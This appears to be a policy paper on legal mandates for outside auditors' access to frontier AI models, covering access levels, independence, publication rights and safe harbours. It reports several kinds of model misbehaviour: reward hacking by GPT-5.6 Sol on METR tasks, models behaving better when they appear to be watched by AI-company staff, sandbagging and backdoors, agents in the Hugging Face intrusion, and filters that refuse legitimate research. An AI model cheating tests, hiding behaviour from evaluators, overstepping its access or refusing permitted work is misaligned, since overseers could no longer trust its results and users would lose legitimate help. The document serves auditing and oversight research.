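So the evidence for the lower levels mostly shows what developers have been willing to provide, which is a weak guide to what an auditor needs. The evidence for level 3 is about how useful the access is, which is a better reason for a mandate. *AI Integrity* (2026), on defending models against tampering, makes a similar case, reporting that white-box methods can often find backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger) that black-box tests miss. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another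 had only an endpoint. Only the team with the weights and data found the hidden objective that the experimenters had planted.

A drafter should copy the menu's entries but not its labels, because the labels don't always match the entries. Charnock and colleagues include reading activations in their general list of grey-box methods but not in level 2, which they call grey-box. They also write that level 1 evaluators lack the time to design their own tests, although level 1 allows 20 business days, which they elsewhere describe as long enough.

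### Information, time and working equipment

The menu gives as much space to information as to the model, and for some questions the information matters more. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

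Another month with the same endpoint might have produced better tasks, but it would not have shown whether the model misbehaves inside OpenAI and has learned to hide it. METR says checking this requires deep access to internal systems, which pre-release evaluations don't normally include. Incident reports OpenAI had shared gave METR some reassurance.

Disclosure can also provide very little information. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. That is better than no disclosure, but full test reports could show whether the developer had tested only the version with safeguards on, or had stopped after one attempt at each question. For its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated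 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A right to have questions answered is worth including, because an auditor can't request a document without knowing it exists.

The European Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues believe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. The rule should count the evaluation period from the day the access works. Otherwise, a developer that sent the password on Monday but did not repair the connection until Friday could count the whole week.

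The definition should also cover whether access works in practice. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a system from access to it. Access also depends on resources, technical usability and whether the result is useful to the recipient. A developer could, for example, let an auditor read activations but provide no software for selecting or storing them. Set-up guides, working tools and an engineer who answers questions are the AI equivalents of the grid's ancillary services.

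### Giving outsiders what staff have

The rule could avoid some of this detail by borrowing the principle of comparability from electricity regulation, so that outsiders get the same access as the developer's own staff. The standard would rise as the technology changed, without an amendment. It would also demand a lot of developers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams may have full access to the model and the way it was trained.

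A developer's staff don't all have the same access. A salesperson may use the public version, while an engineer who trains the model can change its weights. An auditor's access therefore has to be compared with that of staff who do the same job, so an auditor of biological risk would get what the developer's biology testers get. If the developer has no biology testers, there is no one to compare with. The rule therefore also needs a minimum that doesn't depend on what staff do, like the duty FERC places on transmission owners to offer any service they could reasonably provide.

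The post *Model access for third-parties* argues for a version of comparability across the whole safety field, under the name of model access parity. It lists five ways in which outsiders could fall behind, starting with the one its author, Cleo Nardo, expected to be most severe:

1. Non-release. The developer never offers its best model, or offers it only to selected partners such as the military.
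2. Delay. Staff have the model months before anyone else.
3. Safeguards. Refusals and filters restrict outsiders but not staff.
4. Cost and rate limits. Outsiders can buy the model but can't afford to use it as heavily as staff do, or the developer caps their use.
5. Tuning. Staff can retrain the model for their own tasks and outsiders cannot.

Non-release is also the hardest to predict. Nardo gave a chance of perhaps 10 per cent that the mid-2026 generation would be the last on general sale. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 for general use in November, so that generation was not the last.

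The argument about delay depends on progress speeding up. In the forecast that Nardo cites, insiders with a three-month lead do software research about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028, 9 times as fast in February 2029 and 20 times as fast by May. If progress were steady, a three-month delay would disadvantage outsiders much less, and limiting delays would be less urgent.

Nardo did not expect safeguards to matter much and had seen no complaints about them from safety researchers, but several people complained in the comments under the post. One researcher reported that cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Another, at the research organisation Forethought, had used Fable for about five days to review documents and think through strategy, and it still refused fairly often. A third found it unusable for research on how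 models learn, even with toy models. But a fourth had put about two million tokens (fragments of text) of similar work through Fable without trouble. These are anecdotes from the model's first weeks, but they show that the filters caught work well outside their targets.

Evaluators described uneven access to models. One commenter wrote that Apollo Research had no access to a version of Fable without the restrictions on AI research. A commenter from METR did not disclose what access METR had, but wrote that permanent restrictions of that kind would seriously hamper its measurements. In 2023, OpenAI had apparently given outsiders the raw version of GPT-4 after little more than a message, but helpful-only versions were hard to get even then.

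The commenters also disagreed about whether an evaluator with special access should disclose it. One favoured silence because other organisations would start asking for the same access. That may be sensible while evaluators depend on a developer's goodwill, but secrecy would defeat the purpose of a tariff, whose terms are published so that others can claim them.

### Why parity suits use better than study

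Parity works well for researchers who use a model as a tool, because they want the same thing as the developer's staff. The developer can add them to a service it already runs, and anyone can check whether access is equal by comparing dates, limits and refusal rates. Tuning may matter little here, since a model that the developer has tuned for its own research should, Nardo expects, do well on most outside work too.

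One commenter considered access for studying models important. People who study a model want to see its internals and be able to retrain it. They also want to write the beginning of its answer and let it continue, which can show how it behaves after a bad start. Staff who write code with the model may never do any of this, so giving an auditor only the same access as those staff would be too little.

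An auditor may also need something that no employee has, such as an old version of the model that staff no longer use. It might want to run a test that the developer decided against, which is often the reason for hiring an outsider. In other respects, full parity with employees would give the auditor too much access, since someone checking for biological risk doesn't need the developer's unreleased products or internal messages.

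Permission to study a model may not include permission to use it. In the comments, Nardo noted that organisations such as METR handle unreleased models but, as far as Nardo knew, could not use the best internal ones to speed up their own research. A rule that covers both study and use should say so and treat them separately. It can require parity for use, with a limit on delay, but for study it needs a list of what the developer must provide, based on the question the auditor is trying to answer.

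### How much access does a question need?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how the right list varies with the question. They treated an audit as a task with three inputs: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries the auditor can make) and compute. A small neural network, called a probe, served as the auditor. They trained it with each combination of inputs and measured its performance, repeating every combination 64 times to separate the effect of the inputs from luck. If two combinations gave equally good results, the auditor could trade one input for another.

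In the first task the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a lender's model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. With a probe of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

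The gap is measured from outputs, so the main difficulty is seeing enough of them. In the lending example, 100 queries split evenly between the groups would leave a typical sampling error of about 0.10, which is nearly as large as the gap. With 10,000 queries, the error falls to about 0.01. A fairness auditor should therefore negotiate for a large number of queries before asking for access to activations.

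The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. The auditor asks about one case, and the developer returns the model's response to a similar case that gets the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 classifiers for this and scored the probe by AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

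The probe stayed at about 0.5 when given only the model's prediction, regardless of how many queries or how much compute it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. The total of roughly 0.7 is useful but far from proof. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. The result matters for any audit through an endpoint, because the auditor has to trust that the answers come from the model under test. Anthropic's abandoned plan to weaken some of Fable's answers without telling users shows that this concern is realistic.

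The third task used four real language models, all open-weight, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to classify each reply as a lie or not. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Here the first look inside the model was worth the most. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The averages for different combinations were:

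| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor without internal access could thus make up most, but not quite all, of the difference with 30 times as many transcripts. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could fully replace access to the hidden layers. An access rule calibrated on Gemma would therefore have been too strict or too lax for Mistral.

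The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. An auditor looking for deception in a frontier model would face the same problem, because no one can provide labelled examples of lies that haven't been noticed yet.

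Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three inputs can partly replace one another, and that a rule should specify all three together for each purpose. Charnock and colleagues wrote that aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", referring to problems such as backdoors, where knowing the training data does not make up for being unable to look inside the model. The two findings can be reconciled. An auditor can make up for shallower access by asking more questions when enough questions would reveal the answer in the model's outputs. Asking more does not help when the outputs look the same whether or not something is wrong, as in the second task.

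A statute should not include the figures themselves. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used one benchmark in which most of the lies were produced on request. The study did not test for dangerous abilities or measure the value of retraining a model or inspecting its training data. A better auditing method might also achieve more with the same access. "Compute" in the study means the size of the probe, at most 200,000 parameters, which an ordinary laptop can handle. This measure is of little use for estimating the computing power an auditor would need to retrain a frontier model or run it at length.

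### A sample definition for one audit

Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a new model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards prevent this. The service definition might read as follows. The quantities are illustrative, apart from the 20 days, which follow the European Code.

1. **Model.** The developer provides the version it intends to release and, if different, the most capable version its staff use. It identifies each by a code computed from the weights, which changes if they change.
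2. **Safeguards.** The auditor can use each version as the public would receive it, with all classifiers off, and in a helpful-only form. Every answer states which model produced it.
3. **Depth.** Through an endpoint, the auditor can read the model's full reasoning, log-probabilities and last hidden layer, and retrain a copy on its own data. The weights stay on the developer's servers.
4. **Information.** The developer supplies its own biology tests with transcripts, a list of the biology topics it removed from the training data, and the thresholds at which its classifiers act.
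5. **Support.** An engineer answers technical questions within one business day.
6. **Volume.** The auditor may make 200,000 requests and ten retraining runs, at the speed the developer's own testers get.
7. **Time.** The auditor has 20 business days from the day items 1 to 6 work. The developer adds any days lost to faults.
8. **Changes.** If the developer alters the model or its safeguards before release, the auditor gets the new version and five more days. The developer keeps every tested version for two years.
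9. **Comparability.** The auditor may use anything else that the developer's biology testers have used on the model.
10. **Substitution.** The developer may replace an item only if the auditor agrees that the replacement can answer the same question. The audit report describes the change.

Item 3 requires only one hidden layer because one layer gave most of the benefit in the lie-detection task, and a developer will share one layer more readily than all of them. The layer would help the auditor look for sandbagging. If one layer were not enough for a particular model, item 9 would give the auditor whatever the developer's own testers had used.

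Suppose the statute had required only "appropriate access to the model". The developer gives the auditor an endpoint to a preview version for five business days, with the classifiers on and a limit of 100 requests a day. The classifiers divert most of the auditor's questions to a weaker model. Even if no classifier intervened and the model gave a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts, 500 requests would have only a 39 per cent chance of producing one. The auditor reports that it found nothing dangerous, and the developer retrains the model once more before releasing it.

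The developer could call each of these decisions appropriate, citing its security, its release date or what other companies do. Under the ten items, it would have broken items 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and the auditor could have objected to the first three on the opening day.

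## Choosing auditors and protecting their independence

A wires company in Texas must serve every retailer that holds a state certificate and can pay, and it has no say in what the retailer tells the public. Neither rule suits auditors. A retailer can receive power without understanding electrical equipment, but an auditor that cannot design a biology test will learn little from a model, even if the developer provides everything required. The developer also has a strong interest in what the auditor publishes.

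A statute has to specify which outsiders may claim access, who chooses and pays the auditor, and what the developer may cut from the auditor's report. It also has to specify how far it protects people who test models without official standing.

### Who qualifies

FERC's tariff admits wholesale buyers and sellers as a class, regardless of how good they are at their business. Open eligibility would be reasonable for an ordinary endpoint, which developers already sell to almost anyone. It is a poor way to give access to versions with the safeguards turned off, because a single malicious user could do serious harm. The rule would have failed if people admitted under it misused the models, or if so many people applied that competent auditors had to wait.

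A public licence lets an authority check an auditor's competence once rather than before each audit. Texas licenses electricity retailers this way, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for verification organisations. Deciding what the authority should check is harder. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Few organisations could meet that standard for a whole company. Licensing auditors by subject would be more practical. One auditor could qualify for biology and another for the security of the weights.

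The White House Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai wants minimum qualifications, outside review of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from such a requirement, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. Desai also argues that technical evaluators and professional auditors each lack part of the necessary expertise. This seems right, since someone who can make a model misbehave may never have checked whether a company followed its own procedures.

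Evaluators have started to write standards themselves. METR (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard that covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A licensing authority could start from AEF-1, but it should also consult people who aren't seeking a licence.

If the licence were too easy to get, two licensed auditors might reach very different conclusions about the same model, or an incident might expose a danger that an auditor had looked for and missed. If it were too hard to get, there would be few licensees and long waits. This would be a particular problem under the FRONTIER Act, because its duty to hire a verification organisation begins only when the first licence is granted. An authority that licensed nobody would postpone the duty indefinitely. A deadline for the first licensing decisions would reduce this risk.

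### Vetting researchers: the Digital Services Act

Licences suit professional auditing organisations. For researchers, who may need access for only one project, a public body can vet each application. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides for this kind of vetting when researchers seek data from very large online platforms.

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants a video platform's internal data on what it recommends to teenagers, and the platform has its European headquarters in Ireland, as many do. The request goes through five steps:

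1. The team applies to the Irish regulator, either directly or through the Dutch one, which makes an initial assessment.
2. The Irish regulator checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding, can protect the data and need what they are asking for. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.
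3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that providing access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must also propose an alternative.
5. The regulator decides on the changes within another 15 days.

This route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. They allow 80 working days for a decision on an application, so a team that applied on the first day might have waited until about the end of February. That wait is tolerable for a study of teenagers' viewing but would be too long for AI, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had moved on to Fable 5.2 by November. Article 40 also grants vetted status only for the research described in the application.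 An AI rule could instead grant researchers vetted status for perhaps two years and give the regulator ten days to approve each project.

The Act's other route has been in use longer. It lets researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, apply directly to a platform for data that is already public there. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, sought data from X to study the German election of February 2025, and went to court when it didn't get the data. A Berlin court issued an interim order in its favour on 6 February, but X contested the order, and the dispute was still unresolved when the election took place.

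In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for requesting data were burdensome and likely to leave researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service had prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data automatically. The fine was the first under the Digital Services Act and came two years after the Commission opened its case.

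These cases suggest that a right of access is weak if the company runs the application process. They provide less evidence about whether a regulator does better, since the vetted route is much newer and concerns more sensitive data. Even if a regulator approves applications promptly, researchers could still be left waiting for usable data. To reveal such delays, an AI rule should require the regulator to publish the dates when each application was made, when it was approved and when the access first worked, along with any changes the developer obtained.

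The conditions would need some changes for AI. Article 40 requires membership of a research organisation, which would exclude a skilled individual working alone. The many safety researchers who accept free credits from developers might also fail the test of commercial independence. Disclosure would be enough for small amounts of credit, provided the developer could not withdraw the credit over an unwelcome result.

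### Who chooses and who pays

Under the Illinois law and the White House Accord, the developer picks its own auditor. The developer knows which evaluators are competent and can hire one within weeks, without waiting for a public body to set up a scheme. But it can prefer an auditor that asks for little. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and reports favourably, and customers who then mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

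Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator in September 2026 drew public attention to auditor independence. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says the money should come from a common pool or from government. Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

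A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in an evaluator. Under its criteria, an independent evaluator holds no equity in the company it evaluates and does not depend on that company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's fees without much trouble, but its use of Claude Code is harder to reconcile with operational independence. Accenture also helps other businesses deploy AI, and a damaging report on Claude could unsettle clients who had bought Claude on its advice.

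The international ethics code for accountants treats a major client that supplies more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. If an evaluator worked only for the six companies that signed the accord and each paid the same, each would supply about 17 per cent. A rule based only on this threshold would therefore fail every specialist while passing large consultancies with many other ties to developers.

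METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations. It takes no payment from developers for its assessments, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has still been criticized for other ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on METR and similar groups for their closeness to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR.

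Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the companies. People at the companies respond that the research community has always been small, and that former staff know best how to test these models. Both points are true, so excluding everyone with a past connection would leave too few auditors. A rule could instead exclude people from particular audits, for example if they or a spouse hold the developer's shares or sit on its board. US accounting law offers a precedent for handling moves between auditors and developers, since it bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit as the firm's employee within the previous year.

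The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Curi quotes the head of AI at Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells evaluations of AI systems, who complains that many evaluations measure only performance. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. That would solve the shortage of expertise, but each developer would see its competitors' unreleased work and have an incentive to find fault with it.

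### Evidence from Gujarat

The best evidence on separating auditors from their clients comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

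Under the old system, an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit, while true emissions were often well above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment mostly tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than an AI model. A second technician can measure the same chimney, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether a model's risks are acceptable. The result applies best to questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

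In an AI version, developers might pay a levy into a public fund. When an audit was due, the regulator would draw three licensed auditors with the right expertise. The developer could reject one for a stated conflict of interest, and the regulator would choose between the other two. No auditor could audit the same developer for more than three years in a row. In 2026, there are too few qualified organisations for this draw to work in every subject. Until there are more, the developer could nominate its auditor, provided that the regulator had to approve any dismissal.

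If developers continued to choose their own auditors, the signs of a bad system would resemble those in Gujarat. Scores would cluster just on the safe side of any threshold that required a delay, and developers would tend to change auditors after an unfavourable report. Auditors paid from a public fund may instead become careless because their work is guaranteed. The regulator could have a second organisation repeat a sample of tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and publish how often the results differed.

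### Auditors inside the developer's offices

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, each said they would welcome embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, answered on 18 September with an open letter. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the letter's main conditions:

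- Evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
- They can speak to the board and other governing bodies.
- They are free to publish their results, and the company does not retaliate.
- Each company admits several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

The first condition is effectively a comparability requirement. Coalition members stood to do this work themselves, so they had an interest in wide access, but most of the conditions would be just as useful to any auditor that replaced them. Access to the board is especially important because managers who dislike a finding could otherwise keep it from the directors.

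Anthropic then gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that access is of limited use without expertise and repeatable tests.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office with the people they are judging go to Friday drinks, make friends and find it hard to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law who also runs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors mainly need access to people, because giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. An auditor cannot question staff for months without getting to know them. Rotating the auditors would help, as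 would a second team that reads the evidence from outside and never meets the staff.

Evaluators also have a technical reason to test from outside. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator using a staff account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. The rule should also let embedded evaluators test through ordinary accounts that don't identify them.

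Capture would be hard to spot in any one report. Over several years, it might show up as an absence of serious disagreements, or as private reports much harsher than the published ones. There has been at least one public disagreement so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's access to a private version of the risk report and a good deal of other unpublished data did not stop it from disagreeing.

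### What the auditor may publish

Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI offered them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

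*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators decide what to publish. However, it must review and approve new evaluators' reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

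The accounts of the negotiations come from unnamed people, but Anthropic's reply confirms the part that matters most for drafting a statute. A developer with the right to sign off a report can block it. New audit firms are least able to resist pressure from a developer, because they have no reputation to protect them and may hope for more work. A statute should give the developer a fixed period, perhaps ten business days, to point out errors or secrets in a draft, after which the auditor may publish.

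Some redaction is legitimate, since a report on biological risk might contain instructions that nobody should publish. In his proposal, Amodei reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. Chiodo says a developer that starts by reserving redactions has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far if the permitted reasons for redaction are narrow and someone independent can check them. But "proprietary" is a broad reason, because it could cover almost anything a company hasn't published.

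METR deals with redactions by telling readers about them. In a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions and assessed the reason given for each. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR thought one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the internal models of four developers, METR could say that the developers had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

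In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list, as far as it could, what kinds of evidence were missing.

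Much of the difference comes from the subject matter. If a company found that its models had tripled the speed of its research, the figure would be important evidence of risk, but it would also show competitors what was possible. The public can then lose the evidence even if both sides act in good faith. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently, but they cannot check. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it could still redact most of the evidence for them.

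A rule can reduce this loss by requiring that a public authority receive the full report at the same time as the developer, as the FRONTIER Act would require of verification organisations. The authority, or a referee it appoints, could then decide within a few weeks whether each redaction fits one of the listed reasons. The auditor should always be free to state its conclusion, the number of redactions and whether the conclusion depends on the redacted material. If the share of conclusions that did so rose from year to year, readers would have to take more of the public reports on trust.

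### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, shows how these choices interact when a developer invites auditors in voluntarily. It describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail.

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the third visit it gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had taken part. METR wrote that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding and led it to expand and revise the report.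 Without these invitations, the public would have received a much weaker account. A mandated investigation should therefore include the right to return and to see how the developer selected its data.

The questions were also negotiated. METR had published a list of questions for such investigations the day before the agreement. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled items on that list, and OpenAI asked for the other, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was reasonable, but it directs attention to the test rather than to how OpenAI trained the agents. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

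The agreed dates also limited what METR could investigate. OpenAI ended the period on 13 July, the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. In a conference presentation, OpenAI described related behaviour since May and a compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either. If the auditor had set the questions and dates, and the developer could only have added to them, the report would probably have covered both. At a minimum, a rule should require every report to list the questions the auditor wanted to ask but could not.

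OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted it. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone.

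METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident. METR warned that these agents made mistakes and that their biases had probably affected its impressions. An auditor with its own budget could use another company's model to repeat part of the analysis, if the security conditions allowed that model to process the data.

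METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that it was conscious this investigation might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It said these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors admit this, and the admission makes METR easier to trust. It may also be the most useful evidence for someone drafting access rules, because it shows that refusing fees does not make an auditor independent if the developer can decline to invite it again. A statutory right of access would remove much of the pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

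The duty to give outsiders the same access as staff would not have let the investigators query the main model involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators could have tested how the model behaved only under a separate minimum requirement, such as a duty to preserve the model and restore it for them under secure conditions.

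### Testers outside the licensed circle

However many auditors are licensed, people outside the group will find many flaws. For example, a doctoral student may find that a model gives dangerous advice in Welsh that it refuses to give in English. To confirm this, the student has to send hundreds of requests that look like attempts at misuse, and the developer's monitoring system may close the account.

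*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., March 2024) proposes that developers offer researchers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one, a promise not to close their accounts for such work. Because developers cannot easily tell researchers from criminals, the paper suggests that they either let universities or non-profit organisations approve accounts in advance or run an appeals process that gives reasons for each suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

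Developers have adopted the legal promise more readily. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. HackerOne sells services to those companies, so it benefits if the practice spreads. Developers that signed the European Code of Practice have also promised not to retaliate against good-faith testing of systemic risk.

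A company that promises not to sue researchers can still close their accounts. In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from the US law against bypassing digital locks so that they could test AI models. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because the obstacles they described came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law. Anthropic's free credits for safety researchers have the same limitation, because the standard usage policies still apply. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told Curi that the companies' voluntary measures in general rest on "their goodwill".

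A statute could turn both commitments into duties. The student would register the project with a university or another approved body before starting, test only through the student's own account, and report any serious flaw to the developer before publishing it. A developer that suspended the account would have five business days to restore it or justify the suspension to the regulator. The student would have to register in advance because otherwise a criminal could claim to be a researcher after being caught. The safe harbour would not entitle the student to a helpful-only version or to the model's internals, and it would not protect anyone who published working instructions for a weapon.

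This protection would cost developers little, because the student uses a product they already sell. It would also be fairly easy to tell if the protection was failing, because researchers would lose their accounts soon after reporting a flaw, or would post their discoveries anonymously instead of telling the developer. If the safe harbour were too generous, the regulator would find registered projects that sent thousands of harmful requests and never produced a report.

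## Setting prices and sharing limited capacity

Even if a licensed auditor has a right to test a model, the developer may say its servers are full. Owners of power lines told competitors that their lines were full, and sometimes this was true. FERC therefore wrote detailed rules on how owners calculate available capacity, who gets it and what they pay. An AI access rule needs equivalents, because a developer that can claim a shortage or charge any price can keep outsiders away without refusing them.

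### How much room a line has

An owner can offer new customers only what its other obligations leave over. Enverus, an energy-data company, gives the formula in the industry's abbreviations. In words, it is

available capacity = total capability − reliability margin − reserve for local supply − existing commitments

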